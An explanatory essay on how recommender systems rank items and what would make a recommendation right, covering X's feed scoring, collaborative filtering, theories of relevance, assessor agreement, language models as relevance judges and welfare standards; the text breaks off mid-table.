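# How a recommender system can know what is right to recommend

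## What does a recommender system do, and what would it need to know?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items, such as films, posts, songs, products or news articles, from a large stock to show a particular person. Unlike a search engine, it usually does this without a query. When someone opens TikTok or the Netflix home page, for example, it chooses items for them even though they haven't described what they want. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, treat this as the most straightforward difference between recommendation and search. They add that some items could hardly reach people any other way, since nobody searches for news of an event they haven't heard about.

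Recommender systems grew out of efforts to manage overflowing mailboxes and newsgroups. *Recommender Systems—Beyond Matrix Completion* (Jannach, Resnick and colleagues, 2016) traces their history through Tapestry, an email filter from the research centre Xerox PARC that let readers filter messages by other readers' ratings. Tapestry's developers called this collaborative filtering. In 1994, GroupLens automated the process by predicting what a reader would like from the opinions of others. By 2016, Netflix was attributing at least 75% of its downloads and rentals to its recommender.

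The name "recommender system" dates from 1997, when Resnick and Varian, in *Recommender Systems*, preferred it to "collaborative filtering". They reasoned that the people whose opinions a system uses may never knowingly collaborate with those who receive them, and that a system can point out interesting things as well as screen out dull ones. Mateescu, in 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *The Baptism of “Recommender Systems”* (2026), objects that the name presents ranking as friendly advice and draws attention away from its influence. He offers "attention governors" as one alternative. His objection has some merit, although the name was more literal when Resnick and Varian chose it. In the typical system they described, people supplied recommendations and the software passed them on to suitable readers. In a current feed, hardly anyone recommends anything. The software can use an eight-second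 pause in someone's scrolling much as Tapestry used a written note, even though that person has not advised anyone else to stop there. The word "recommender" also creates an expectation, because we assume that whoever recommends a book knows something about the book and about us.

### How a feed gets its order

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a fairly concrete example. It released code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and updated the release in May. The media research institute Leibniz-HBI, in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, doubts that publishing part of the code settles much, so what follows is X's own account of its system, not an independent audit. The system broadly resembles those of other large platforms.

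The system gathers candidates first, because examining every post for every visitor would take too much computation. A quick, rough selection narrows the posts to a few hundred, according to Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). X (2026) draws its candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts everywhere else. To search the second group, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

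A larger model, a neural network adapted from X's chatbot Grok, now takes each surviving post and estimates the probability of fifteen separate actions. Will this user like it, reply, repost, click, watch the video, linger? Will they mark it "not interested", mute the author, block the author, report the post? A weighted sum then turns the fifteen probabilities into one number:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

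Here $w_i$ is the weight of action $i$, positive for likes and reposts and negative for blocks and reports. The software lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise crowd the feed, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, sorts the posts by score, and takes the top of the list.

The weights can reverse the order of two posts even when the predictions about the user stay the same. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a "not interested" −20. A recipe with a 6% chance of a like, 0.2% of a reply and 0.1% of a "not interested" scores 0.06 + 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.06. A quarrelsome post with chances of 2%, 1% and 0.2% scores 0.02 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.08, so it ranks above the recipe. If a reply counts 2 instead of 10, the recipe scores 0.044 and the quarrelsome post scores 0, so the recipe ranks first.

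Facebook adopted a score of this kind in 2018 under the name "meaningful social interactions", and staff set its weights by hand, according to Narayanan's reconstruction. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports one reading of a published file, in which Twitter in 2023 counted a like half as much as a retweet, and a reply that the author answered as much as 75 retweets. A number like 75 reflects a decision about which behaviour the company wants more of, or which it takes to be the better sign of something else, so the company could not find it just by watching users more closely. X calls its weighted sum a "relevance score", though people have argued for decades about what "relevance" means.

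According to Narayanan, companies build the score from behaviour for a practical reason. A company may care about revenue, contented users and perhaps civic life, but it has no good way to trace any of these back to the decision to show one post to one person at one moment. Clicks and watch time are available immediately and for every post, so they serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one the company can't measure directly. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok with little more than 5%. He attributes this to people being hard to predict, and thinks the systems are much better at finding which posts will suit a group, whether large or small.

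### Predicting one person from others

The system estimates these probabilities mostly from other people's behavior. Ruth, an invented user, watches cooking clips late at night, often to the end. She also says she wants to learn Spanish. The table shows the percentage of each clip that she and two other invented users watched.

| | Ramen | Knife skills | Football highlights | Spanish lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
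| Ruth | 90 | 80 | 10 | ? |
| Ivan | 100 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Joan | 20 | 10 | 90 | 70 |

Ruth has never come across the Spanish lesson, so her row has no figure for it. Collaborative filtering estimates one from the figures of people who resemble her. Over the three clips they all saw, Ivan's figures differ from Ruth's by 10 points on average and Joan's by about 73. One simple rule weights each person by one divided by that difference, so Ivan counts about seven times as much as Joan. The weighted average of their figures for the Spanish lesson is then about 17%, compared with 40% for a plain average. A system that ranks by expected watching would put the lesson well below the next noodle clip.

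The calculation doesn't refer to food, football or languages, and it would work just as well without the column headings. The method's great strength is that nobody has to describe the items. Real tables are much larger and nearly empty. When Netflix offered a million-dollar prize in 2006 for better predictions, it released 100 million ratings from half a million customers, and the successful entrants relied on a technique called matrix factorisation. Their programs gave every user and every film a short list of numbers, and adjusted the lists until multiplying a user's list by a film's roughly reproduced the known ratings. The same multiplication then predicted the missing ones. One of the numbers might turn out to track how funny a film is, though nothing in the program labels it that way. X's retrieval step, with its two matching lists, descends from this idea.

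Personal details such as age or location help when someone has just joined but soon stop mattering much. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves behind reactions to more than half a million videos.

### What counts as evidence

The figures in Ruth's row are engagement, meaning recorded behaviour toward an item, such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and comments. Implicit feedback is evidence that software infers from what people do, while explicit feedback is evidence that people give on purpose, such as a star rating or a survey answer. Jannach and colleagues note that a cell in the table can hold either kind, as a rating from one to five or a value inferred from clicks, purchases or time spent. This is convenient for the mathematics, but once the feedback reaches the algorithm as a number, there may be little to distinguish an item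 Ruth said she loved from one she left running.

The question mark in Ruth's row concerns exposure, which means that an item appeared in front of a user. Users can't react to items they were never shown, so her missing entry isn't evidence that she dislikes Spanish lessons.

Economists call a preference inferred from a person's choices a revealed preference, and one the person reports when asked a stated preference. Ruth's nights of watching ramen clips are evidence of a revealed preference, and her remark about Spanish is a stated one. Platforms have begun to collect stated preferences in ordinary language. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announces tools that let Facebook users type what they want to see more or less of. The ranking system combines this text with the interests it has inferred from their behaviour. Ruth could type "Spanish for beginners", but Meta does not explain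 how much weight the system would give that request against two years of watching ramen clips. Her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, may differ from both what she chooses and what she says she wants.

Engineers have two main ways of checking whether a recommender works. In offline evaluation, they hide some of the known entries in the table and measure how closely the algorithm predicts them. This uses data they already have, so nobody is shown a new recommendation. In an A/B test, they assign users at random to two versions of the system and compare what happens. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck is an effect of the version. Jannach and colleagues list sales, activity on the site and returning customers among the usual measures. An A/B test can establish that version B keeps Ruth up later, but whether that counts for or against B depends on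 what the company decided to measure.

### From the log to the recommendation

Someone might justify putting another ramen clip at the top of Ruth's feed at midnight with four inferences. She has finished similar clips before, so she will probably finish this one. That means she wants to see it, so seeing it is good for her, so the system should show it. The argument moves from logged behaviour to predicted behaviour, then to what the user wants, what is good for the user, and what the system should do. Each inference can fail while the others hold.

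Engineers have studied the step from log to prediction the most, but it is less reliable than the volume of data suggests. A log covers only what people came across, and people mostly try what they already expect to like. Jannach and colleagues cite a study in which listeners' ratings of randomly assigned songs were distributed very differently from their ratings of songs they had picked themselves. People also attend more to items near the top of the feed, so their clicks depend partly on the layout. A system that predicts Ruth's response to cooking clips very well might have no basis for predicting her response to Spanish lessons. An offline test on her past behaviour would not reveal this, because the entries hidden from the system would also be cooking clips.

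Even a perfect forecast of behaviour doesn't show what the behaviour means. In a study of 715 American users of X, Epstein, Bernstein and colleagues found that people reply to posts in order to argue with them, according to NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs*. A system that treats replies as a sign of interest will show people more of what annoys them. Elon Musk has announced new models for X that predict how long people will view a post and whether they will read it to the end, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that a heated argument can hold a reader as well as a useful explanation can. Deliberate ratings don't fully solve the problem. In an example from Jannach and colleagues, a traveller on a tight budget may agree that a Michelin-starred restaurant deserves five stars and still be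 annoyed to have it recommended. Ruth might want the Spanish or the noodles, and they compete for the same half hour. We can't assume that her remark about Spanish reveals her real preference and that the noodles are only a habit, because people also profess ambitions they would be sorry to have anyone act on.

The oldest of these gaps, familiar from ordinary life, is between what people want and what benefits them. Stray and colleagues pose a hard version. Suppose a platform can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and suppose research indicates that dieting videos harm such people. Is the platform permitted, or even obliged, to override that person's expressed wish to see dieting videos? Ruth's case is milder but in one way harder, because no research settles it. The clips may be making her lose sleep, or they may be her one quiet hour of the day, and her log would look the same either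 way. Some people would reject any such override and hold that a platform's business is to give adults what they want and let them judge what is good for them. That position is respectable, but it depends entirely on the platform having correctly identified what they want.

Finally, even if the system correctly judged that a Spanish lesson would do Ruth more good than a ramen clip, it wouldn't follow that it should show her the lesson. At midnight she might skip it and come to resent the next one. A recommendation is usually one item in a list, and its value depends on the other items. After one Harry Potter film, a second adds less. Other people's interests count too, including those of the cooks who make a living from their clips, the company that pays for the servers, and sometimes people who never use the platform. There are also limits on what the company may look into. Stray and colleagues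 observe that privacy can count against inferring a user's illness even where early knowledge would help. Whatever the system shows Ruth then goes into the log, so if it shows ramen again, tomorrow's evidence about her will include one more ramen clip and still nothing about Spanish.

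## What does it mean for an item to be relevant to someone?

The word "relevance" came to recommender systems from information retrieval, the study of how to find documents in large collections. X uses the word for a prediction of likes and replies, but retrieval researchers used it for a relation between a document and the person who needs it, and they never agreed on what that relation is. In *Relevance*, Mizzaro discusses about 160 papers on the subject and still describes the concept as "not completely understood".

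An item is always relevant to something, though speakers often leave out what. Saracevic (2007) finds that almost every definition of relevance fits a template he drew up in 1975. The template defines relevance as the degree (or measure, or estimate) of some fit (or correspondence, or utility) between a document and a query (or a request, or a need), as determined by a user (or a judge, or a specialist). People who fill in the template differently can disagree about whether an item is relevant without disagreeing about any fact. Recommendation needs a fairly broad definition, in which relevance is the relation between an item and a person's need, interest or situation that makes the item worth showing.

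### One article about miso

Suppose Ruth has invited Joan, who has coeliac disease and can't eat gluten, to dinner. Ruth has a jar of miso from a small workshop, so she types the workshop's name and asks whether its miso contains gluten. The collection she is searching includes a magazine article about the workshop. One sentence in the article mentions that the makers ferment their soybeans with barley, but the word "gluten" never appears. Is the article relevant?

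William Cooper's answer, in *A definition of relevance for information retrieval* (1971), uses logic. He treats a yes-or-no question as a pair of statements, here "this miso contains gluten" and "this miso does not contain gluten". A stored sentence $s$ is relevant if it belongs to a set $M$ of stored sentences that proves one of the two, with nothing in the set to spare. Writing $p$ for the statement that $M$ proves, the conditions are:

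$$s \in M, \qquad M \models p, \qquad M \setminus \{m\} \not\models p \ \text{ for every } m \in M$$

The symbol $\models$ means "logically implies". If another document contains the sentence "miso fermented with barley contains gluten", that sentence and the one about barley together settle Ruth's question. Both are relevant because neither is enough without the other. The last condition excludes unnecessary sentences. Without it, "Kyoto is in Japan" would also count as relevant, because the set would still imply the answer if someone added it.

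When the definition is extended from sentences to documents, a document is relevant if it contains at least one relevant sentence. The miso article therefore qualifies, which seems right, but a 900-page encyclopedia containing the same sentence is equally relevant by this definition. The definition also doesn't require the sentence to be true. Cooper claimed mathematical precision only for question-answering systems that work in a formal language. For ordinary prose, he offered the definition as a conceptual aid.

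Patrick Wilson, a philosopher who worked on library science, revised this account in 1973 and called his version "situational relevance". He took into account what the person already knows and is trying to do, and he also counted evidence that makes an answer more or less probable without proving it. If the article says only that the workshop *usually* uses barley, Ruth can't deduce anything about her jar. The sentence is still relevant on Wilson's account, because it ought to make her hesitate. If Joan cancels, the sentence no longer matters for the evening, although the logical relation Cooper described hasn't changed.

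Cooper moved in a similar direction in a two-part 1973 paper on measuring retrieval, where he argued for judging a system by the utility of its results to the user. Utility includes quality, novelty, credibility and whatever else the user cares about besides the topic. By this standard, the encyclopedia does worse than the article, and a photograph of the ingredients label does better than both. The drawback is that nobody can determine utility from the documents alone, whereas a logician could in principle check the 1971 definition without meeting Ruth.

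Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, argued that several kinds of relevance operate at once. His later review lists five, and each leads to a different judgment of the miso article.

| Kind | What the item is related to | Verdict on the miso article |
|---|---|---|
| System | The query, as an algorithm matches it | Weak if the algorithm matches words, since "gluten" is missing |
| Topical | The subject of the query | Partial: the article is about miso but not about gluten |
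| Cognitive | What the user knows and can take in | Strong if the barley is news to Ruth, nil if she has read the label |
| Situational | The task or problem at hand | Strong while Joan is coming, nil if she cancels |
| Affective | The user's goals, motives and emotions | Mixed: it spares Ruth a disaster and spoils a menu she was looking forward to |

Birger Hjørland thinks this approach pays too much attention to the individual's mind. In a 2002 paper, which Saracevic summarises, he argues that relevance depends on the state of knowledge in a field, and that the criteria for it differ between schools of thought about knowledge. An empiricist would want a laboratory measurement of the gluten, while a pragmatist would ask what happens to people with coeliac disease who eat such miso. His argument has some force in Ruth's case. If she believes that gluten occurs only in wheat, she'll read the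 sentence about barley, feel no change in her state of mind and judge the article irrelevant. A dietitian would rightly tell her that it is relevant, so relevance can't simply be whatever the user reports.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether an item must first match a person's topic to be relevant. Dagobert Soergel defines three kinds of relevance, each requiring the one before: an item is topically relevant if it can help answer the question, pertinent if the user can also understand and use it, and useful if it also contains something new to them. Others reply that people find relevance where no topic matches. Don Swanson and Neil Smalheiser spent a decade connecting seemingly unrelated medical literatures, and clinical tests later confirmed links they had inferred. The disagreement is partly about wording, because the miso article fits Soergel's phrase "can help answer" even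 though a word-matching program would miss it. But Saracevic draws a practical distinction from it between weak relevance, which is a match of topics, and strong relevance, which is what people work out beyond that match. He thinks systems produce weak relevance, and that experts are better than beginners at finding strong relevance.

### Ranking by probability

A search engine has to decide which items to put first, but it rarely has to declare an item relevant. Stephen Robertson's probability ranking principle, published in 1977, is that a system should rank items from most to least likely to be relevant to the user, estimating those probabilities as accurately as its data allow, and that no other order will serve users better on average.

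The proof is short. Suppose a user gains one unit from each relevant item and nothing from the rest, reads from the top and stops after $k$ items. If item $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being relevant, then

$$E[\text{relevant items in the first } k] = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

If a less probable item stands above a more probable one, swapping them raises the sum for every stopping point between the two positions and leaves it unchanged for all others. Repeating this until no such pair remains sorts the items by probability, so that order is best wherever the user stops. A fixed penalty for each irrelevant item doesn't change the best order, because an item's expected gain still rises with $p_i$.

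This assumes three things. The probabilities have to be calibrated, so that of the items with an estimate of 70%, about 70% turn out relevant. All relevant items have to be worth the same, so an article that saves a dinner party counts the same as one that passes the time. And an item's value can't depend on what else is in the list. People often call this last assumption "independence", which is a little misleading. The sum above is correct even if two items are always relevant or irrelevant together, because expected values add up regardless. But the *benefit* to the user has to add up too, and very often it doesn't.

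Suppose 60% of people who search for "jaguar" want pages about the car and 40% want pages about the animal. Each car page then has a 0.6 probability of being relevant, and each animal page has a 0.4 probability. If the search engine has room for two results and ranks pages by their probability of relevance, it will show two car pages.

| Two results | Expected relevant pages per user | Users with at least one relevant page |
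|---|---|---|
| Car, car | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 60% |
| Car, animal | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 100% |

Both columns are correct. The principle maximises the first column, but the second is the one that matters if everyone needs only one good page. The mistake is to give the second car page credit for users whom the first car page has already satisfied. A better rule is to choose the next page by how likely it is to help someone whom the pages above it haven't helped. Anyone left unsatisfied by a car page wanted the animal, so another car page has probability 0 of helping them and an animal page has probability 1.

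Which list is better depends on how much a second page on the same subject is worth to a user. If the second page gives a fraction $v$ of the value of the first, two car pages yield $0.6(1+v)$ per user and the mixed pair yields 1, so the car pages are better only when $v$ is greater than two thirds. That might be true of people comparing prices before they buy and is surely false of people who want to know a top speed, but the recommender can't tell them apart by the query.

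William Goffman had made the general point in 1964, arguing that a document's relation to the query is necessary but not sufficient to determine its relevance, because its relations to the other documents also matter. Experiments give him some support. Saracevic (2007) concludes in the second half of his review that people are more likely to judge a document relevant if they see it early in a long list, although order doesn't matter when the list is short. He also cites a study by Louise Su in which 40 library users rated their searches on 20 measures, and the value of the results as a whole was the best indicator of success. X's score applies the probability ranking principle with weighted actions in place of relevance. Its penalty for authors who crowd the feed corrects for overlap, but only crudely, because two strangers can post the same joke.

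### When nobody has asked for anything

Two of Saracevic's five kinds of relevance, system and topical, relate an item to a query. Ruth hasn't entered a query when she opens her feed at midnight, so strictly speaking those two don't apply. The other three relate a clip to her knowledge, her situation and her motives. Together they are roughly the strong relevance that Saracevic thinks people can work out and systems mostly can't. Swanson went further in 1986. He considered the requester the final judge of relevance in this subjective sense, called it a mental experience, and judged the problem of describing it for a search "essentially intractable".

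When there is no query, engineers use the person's history instead. This restores something like topical relevance, with the history as the topic, and it works well enough to run a business. But Ruth's history records what she did, whereas in a query she would be trying, however clumsily, to say what she needs now. Searching also shows that a person wants something. Ruth at midnight may want nothing that the platform has, and the system will rank some item first even if she doesn't.

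The jaguar problem changes too when both interests belong to one person. The 60% and the 40% were different people, and a user who got the wrong sort of page could try again with "jaguar animal". Ruth is in the mood for ramen on 60% of nights and for Spanish on 40%. Ranking by probability fills two places with ramen every night, which fails her on 40% of nights. One clip of each kind suits her every night, provided that one is enough. But she can't correct the system by typing a new query. On a Spanish night she just scrolls past the ramen, and the system has to guess why.

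A person's needs can also change while their profile stays the same. Pertti Vakkari and Nanna Hakala followed 11 students for a term as they worked on their research proposals. The share of retrieved references that the students judged relevant fell from 23% at the beginning to 11% in the middle and 13% at the end, while the criteria they applied hardly changed. Saracevic sees the same pattern across eight such studies, in which people keep applying much the same criteria but judge documents differently as their work advances. The sample of students is small, but the finding fits ordinary experience. A beginner's Spanish lesson is relevant to Ruth until she has learned what is in it, but a system that has learned that she likes beginner's lessons may keep offering them.

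Most of this research concerns people with a task, such as students with essays to write and doctors with patients. In a study closer to how people use a feed, Yunjie Xu asked 113 undergraduates to browse the web for self-education or relaxation and then evaluate two of the pages they had found. Topic, novelty and reliability contributed to a page's relevance when the students wanted knowledge. When they wanted fun, topic and ease of understanding contributed, but novelty didn't. If that holds outside one group of students, a single score for a clip's relevance to Ruth combines at least two standards, and the same clip can be relevant or not depending on why she opened the app.

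### Who can judge?

To test a retrieval system, researchers need somebody to decide which documents are relevant. In the first large attempt, which C. D. Gull reported in 1956, two organisations with rival indexing methods each ran 98 requests against the same 15,000 documents and made their own relevance judgements. One judged 2,200 documents relevant and the other 1,998, but the two sets were largely different. After each group had reviewed the other's choices and accepted some of them, their agreement was still only 30.9%, and the evaluation collapsed. According to Saracevic, evaluators learned from this never to use more than one judge per query.

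Later studies did little to improve the figure.

| Study | Who judged | Agreement on what is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Lesk and Salton (1968) | The people who posed the queries, and eight others | 30% |
| Shaw and colleagues (1991) | Four groups, from the researcher who wrote the queries to a medical bibliographer | 40% |
| Janes and McKinney (1992) | Four students with real requests, and eight other students | 68% |
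| Wallis and Thom (1996) | The original judges and two new ones | 48% |
| Voorhees (2000), first test | The author of each topic and two further assessors | 30% |

Saracevic puts the usual overlap between different judges' relevance judgments at around 30%. It rises to 80% or more among experts under laboratory conditions and falls with each judge added. Less expert judges are also more lenient. He warns that the studies used different methods and mostly student participants, so these findings are closer to hypotheses than to constants.

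These figures make people seem to disagree more than they do. Overlap is usually the number of documents that both judges call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. If two judges read 100 documents and each picks 10, with 5 in common, their overlap is 5 out of 15, or 33%, even though they agree on 90 of the 100. People easily agree on which documents are irrelevant. They also agree more about the most relevant ones. In a study by Vakkari and Eero Sormunen, 26 students picked out only 45% of the documents that official assessors had marked relevant, but 83% of those marked highly relevant.

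Some of the remaining disagreement has causes other than carelessness. Saracevic suggests that one collection may contain several sets of documents relevant to the same request, and that each judge selects one. That seems plausible for the miso question, where Ivan, who doesn't know about Joan, might reasonably prefer a page of nutritional data to the article about the workshop. An outside judge of Ruth's midnight feed would have even less information. Ruth can judge better than anyone whether a clip suited her mood, but her ratings are noisy too, and the dietitian shows that she can be mistaken about what helps her.

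Ellen Voorhees found that disagreement between assessors about which documents were relevant had little effect on how search techniques ranked. She used data from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, where teams have compared search systems on shared collections since 1992. In one test, two additional assessors rejudged up to 400 documents per topic for 49 topics, and Voorhees scored 33 retrieval techniques against different versions of the verdicts. In a second test, assessors at the University of Waterloo judged more than 13,000 documents for 50 topics, and she scored 74 techniques. The overlap between assessors was about 30% in one test and 33% in the other, but pairs of techniques seldom changed places.

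Averaging explains much of this surprising result. An assessor's quirks help a technique on one topic and hurt it on another, and over 50 topics they largely cancel out. That stability disappears when there is less averaging. Robert Burgin compared six ways of representing documents and found no noticeable differences in overall performance between four sets of judges, but many on individual queries. Voorhees later found that the systems best at retrieving highly relevant pages were not the ones best at retrieving relevant pages in general. So imperfect judges can show that one system beats another across many requests, but not that it was right about a particular article for a particular person, which is the problem a recommender faces every time someone opens the app.

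### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to judge relevance. The model receives a query, a document and a description of what counts as relevant, and returns a grade. It can grade in an afternoon what would take human assessors months, and it can probably draw on facts that most assessors don't know, such as that barley contains gluten.

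Voorhees's experiments provide an obvious argument for using a model to judge relevance. If an evaluator can replace one person with another who shares only 30% of their choices and still get the same ranking of systems, then a model that agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other should be good enough too.

Ian Soboroff, who works on TREC at the US standards agency NIST, objects that using a model to judge relevance is circular. Deciding whether a document is relevant to a query is the same task the systems are being tested on, so the model is in effect another system of the same kind. When evaluators treat its judgments as the truth, they are measuring how closely each system resembles the model.

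Suppose ten documents in a collection would help Ruth. The model marks eight of them as relevant, along with two that are useless. When systems are tested against the model's labels, one that returns the model's ten documents scores 100%, while one that returns the ten that would help Ruth scores 80%. The test therefore ranks the worse system higher, and the better system can raise its score only by making the model's mistakes.

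Human assessors impose the same ceiling. If Ivan had done the judging, a system that served Ruth perfectly would have lost points wherever he differed from her. But none of the competing systems is built on Ivan's judgments, so his errors affect them all more or less at random, which is presumably why the errors average out over 50 topics. Many current retrieval systems use language models to rank documents, sometimes the same model that does the judging or a closely related one. An error that judge and competitor share doesn't average out, because it counts in that competitor's favour on every topic where it occurs.

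The dispute therefore depends more on where a model disagrees with people, and whether the systems under test make the same mistakes, than on how often it agrees with them. A high rate of agreement can't settle either question. Nor can evidence that model and human judges ranked last year's systems alike, if engineers have since tuned this year's systems to score well with the model. Human judgments of at least a sample of documents would help, especially if the sample includes those on which the strongest systems differ.

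Using a model to grade relevance is more circular for a feed. A model can grade the miso article against Ruth's question, but to grade a clip for her at midnight, it would have to infer what she wants from her history, which the recommender already used to choose the clip. If both systems infer from two years of ramen clips that she wants more ramen, the grade will match the recommendation without adding any evidence about what she wants.

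## What would make one recommendation right and another wrong?

When a feed shows Ruth a ramen clip at midnight, its designer may be claiming that she will watch it, that she would prefer it to the other available clips, or that she has good reason to watch it. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false.

Suppose Ruth has a job interview at nine the next morning. On nights like this she finishes 90% of the ramen clips she sees and 70% of the knife-sharpening clips, which start slowly. A feed that shows one clip at a time and ranks by expected completion will choose the ramen clip, and she'll probably watch it. But if the two clips had appeared side by side, she would have picked the knife-sharpening one, because her own knife is blunt and she has seen plenty of ramen. Given the interview, though, she has most reason to skip both and go to bed.

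Ruth might also prefer a Spanish lesson on a free evening, and have good reason to watch it, but scroll past because its title is dull. An engineer can check a prediction of what she will watch against the log, and could check her preference by offering her the lesson and another clip at the same time. To check whether she has good reason to watch the lesson, the engineer would need to know what makes a choice good for her, which people have long disagreed about.

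### Five standards

*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) distinguishes three families of theory about what makes someone well off: having the right mental states, such as pleasure; getting what one prefers; or having certain goods, such as health and friendship, whether or not one wants them. This list is more useful for judging recommendations if it separates people's actual preferences from those they would have if better informed, and adds the purpose of the service.

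If a recommendation is right when it gives Ruth what she actually prefers, then she decides what is worth watching. A company that has never met her shouldn't decide that her interest in noodles is unworthy. But people often prefer things because they have the facts wrong. Ruth might want a clip on bottling broth at home without knowing that its method risks botulism. The clip would satisfy her preference, even though eating the broth could poison her. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, use the economists' term "dirty" for preferences that rest on misinformation or confusion.

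A natural fix is to count only what Ruth would prefer if she were properly informed. This deals with the broth case without imposing anyone else's tastes on her. But it's unclear how informed she should be, because a Ruth who knew everything would already speak Spanish and have no use for a beginner's lesson. Defenders can reply that what matters is what the informed Ruth would want for the actual Ruth. That answers the objection but gives an engineer little to work with. Milano and colleagues point out that the philosopher Daniel Hausman's more promising methods for identifying such preferences require seeing how someone chooses when the same options are presented in several ways, and having some idea of what that person knows and how well they reason. Recommenders rarely have either. People may also have no consistent set of preferences to identify.

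Perhaps this is too elaborate for an app that people open to relax, and a recommendation is right simply if it gives Ruth a good experience. That would explain why a silly clip can be a good recommendation. But she might be delighted by a video of a staged dog rescue, and many people would think the deception matters even if she never learned of it. Robert Nozick made the same point on a larger scale in 1974 with his experience machine, an imaginary device that could supply any experience one liked. Conversely, a report that her tap water contains lead could be the best recommendation she gets all year, yet give her no pleasure.

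A list of objective goods would favour the water report. It would also explain what is wrong with a system that teaches people to want very little and then supplies it, which is hard to explain in terms of pleasure or satisfied preferences. But somebody has to write the list and apply it to people who may reject it. The list also gives little guidance on which clip to show, because health is a reason to suggest bed, education is a reason to suggest Spanish, and friendship is a reason to suggest the stupid video that Ivan sent.

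Finally, some services have a purpose of their own. A newspaper may want its readers to see local politics even if they click on it less than football. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, by Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, describes a method that adjusts what individual readers receive so that each category of article makes up a specified share of recommendations overall. Purpose is often the easiest standard to apply, because the service can state it in advance. But fulfilling a service's purpose may not benefit its users, just as a slot machine that works as intended does not benefit the gambler.

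For a general feed, informed preference is probably the most defensible of the five standards, since it corrects people's mistakes without changing their aims. It is also about the hardest to observe, but often that doesn't matter because the standards agree. On a free afternoon, Ruth would want the knife-sharpening clip with or without more information, and she would enjoy it and learn from it.

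### Khosrowi and Beck's argument

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommenders depends on a standard of this kind but lacks a coherent one. They explain their reasoning in more detail in an earlier abstract, printed in the conference book of INEM (2025), a network for the study of economic methodology. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Researchers usually present recommenders as systems that estimate what users prefer and then find items to match.
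2. This amounts to a justification: recommenders are worth having because they make users better off, and users are better off when they get what they prefer.
3. The justification works only if the systems have genuine information about preferences, and only if they are preferences whose satisfaction benefits people.
4. The field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related that would show this. It gestures instead at older economic theories in which people have stable preferences and reveal them by choosing, and decades of behavioural research count against those theories.
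5. So the justification is defective as it stands.

Most of the detail in Khosrowi and Beck's argument supports its third and fourth steps. They begin with content-based filtering, which recommends items whose listed characteristics resemble those of items a person has liked. Those characteristics might have nothing to do with why the person liked the items. Ruth may watch a cook for his dry jokes, while the database records only "noodles" and "Japan". Data on behaviour avoid this problem but have others. What the system shows people may change what they click on without satisfying what they really care about. They may watch trashy television on impulse even though, all things considered, they would prefer not to. The recommendations may also change the preferences that are supposed to justify them.

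When engagement or purchases rise, it is still unclear whether users have gained. None of this shows that recommenders make anyone worse off, which is a broader claim and much harder to defend.

The first step has reasonable support. *Recommendations with a Purpose*, by Jannach and Adomavicius, looked at 63 long papers from two years of the field's main conference and found that about 85% measured accuracy in predicting ratings or ranking items. *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, written by economists for Tech Policy Press, describes industry's engagement metrics as resting on an unstated theory of revealed preference. But a researcher can use an accuracy metric because it is convenient, without holding any theory of welfare.

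A company could also reject the second step and say that it offers adults a service they are free to leave, without promising to improve their lives. This position is consistent, but a company that takes it can no longer answer a complaint about harm by pointing out that its users got what they preferred.

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing theory. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) uses discrete-choice economics, which infers how much people value options from which ones they pick, and makes use of prices. It relies on an axiom from R. Duncan Luce, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If each option $a$ has a value $v_a$, the probability of choosing it from a set $S$ is

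$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{v_a}{\sum_{b \in S} v_b}$$

If Ruth values a ramen clip and a Spanish lesson equally, the formula gives each a probability of one half. Add a second, almost identical ramen clip and the lesson's probability falls to one third. In reality, the two ramen clips would mostly compete with each other, and she would still choose the lesson about half the time. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* acknowledges that the axiom may fail and suggests more complex models as a remedy. Because the theory is now explicit, people can see where it goes wrong, which is the kind of progress Khosrowi and Beck ask for. But the theory is hard to apply to Ruth's feed because nothing in the feed has a price.

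### Is a modest proxy enough?

A good reply to all this is that a record of choices might be useful without a theory of welfare, just as a thermometer is useful to people who have no theory of heat. On Hausman's evidential account, preferences don't constitute welfare but are often good evidence of it, because people tend to know and pursue their own interests. Beck, in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, notes Hausman's suggestion that correcting people's preferences for mistakes could make them good evidence in more cases. On this view, a recommender can do without a complete theory of welfare if it has signals that go up, on the whole, when people benefit.

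The weak point is "on the whole", since a recommender doesn't show people a typical sample of the catalogue. Take an invented stock of 1,000 clips:

| Clips | Chance that Ruth finishes one | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 500 dull | 10% | 0 |
| 490 good | 50% | +1 |
| 10 compulsive | 90% | −1 |

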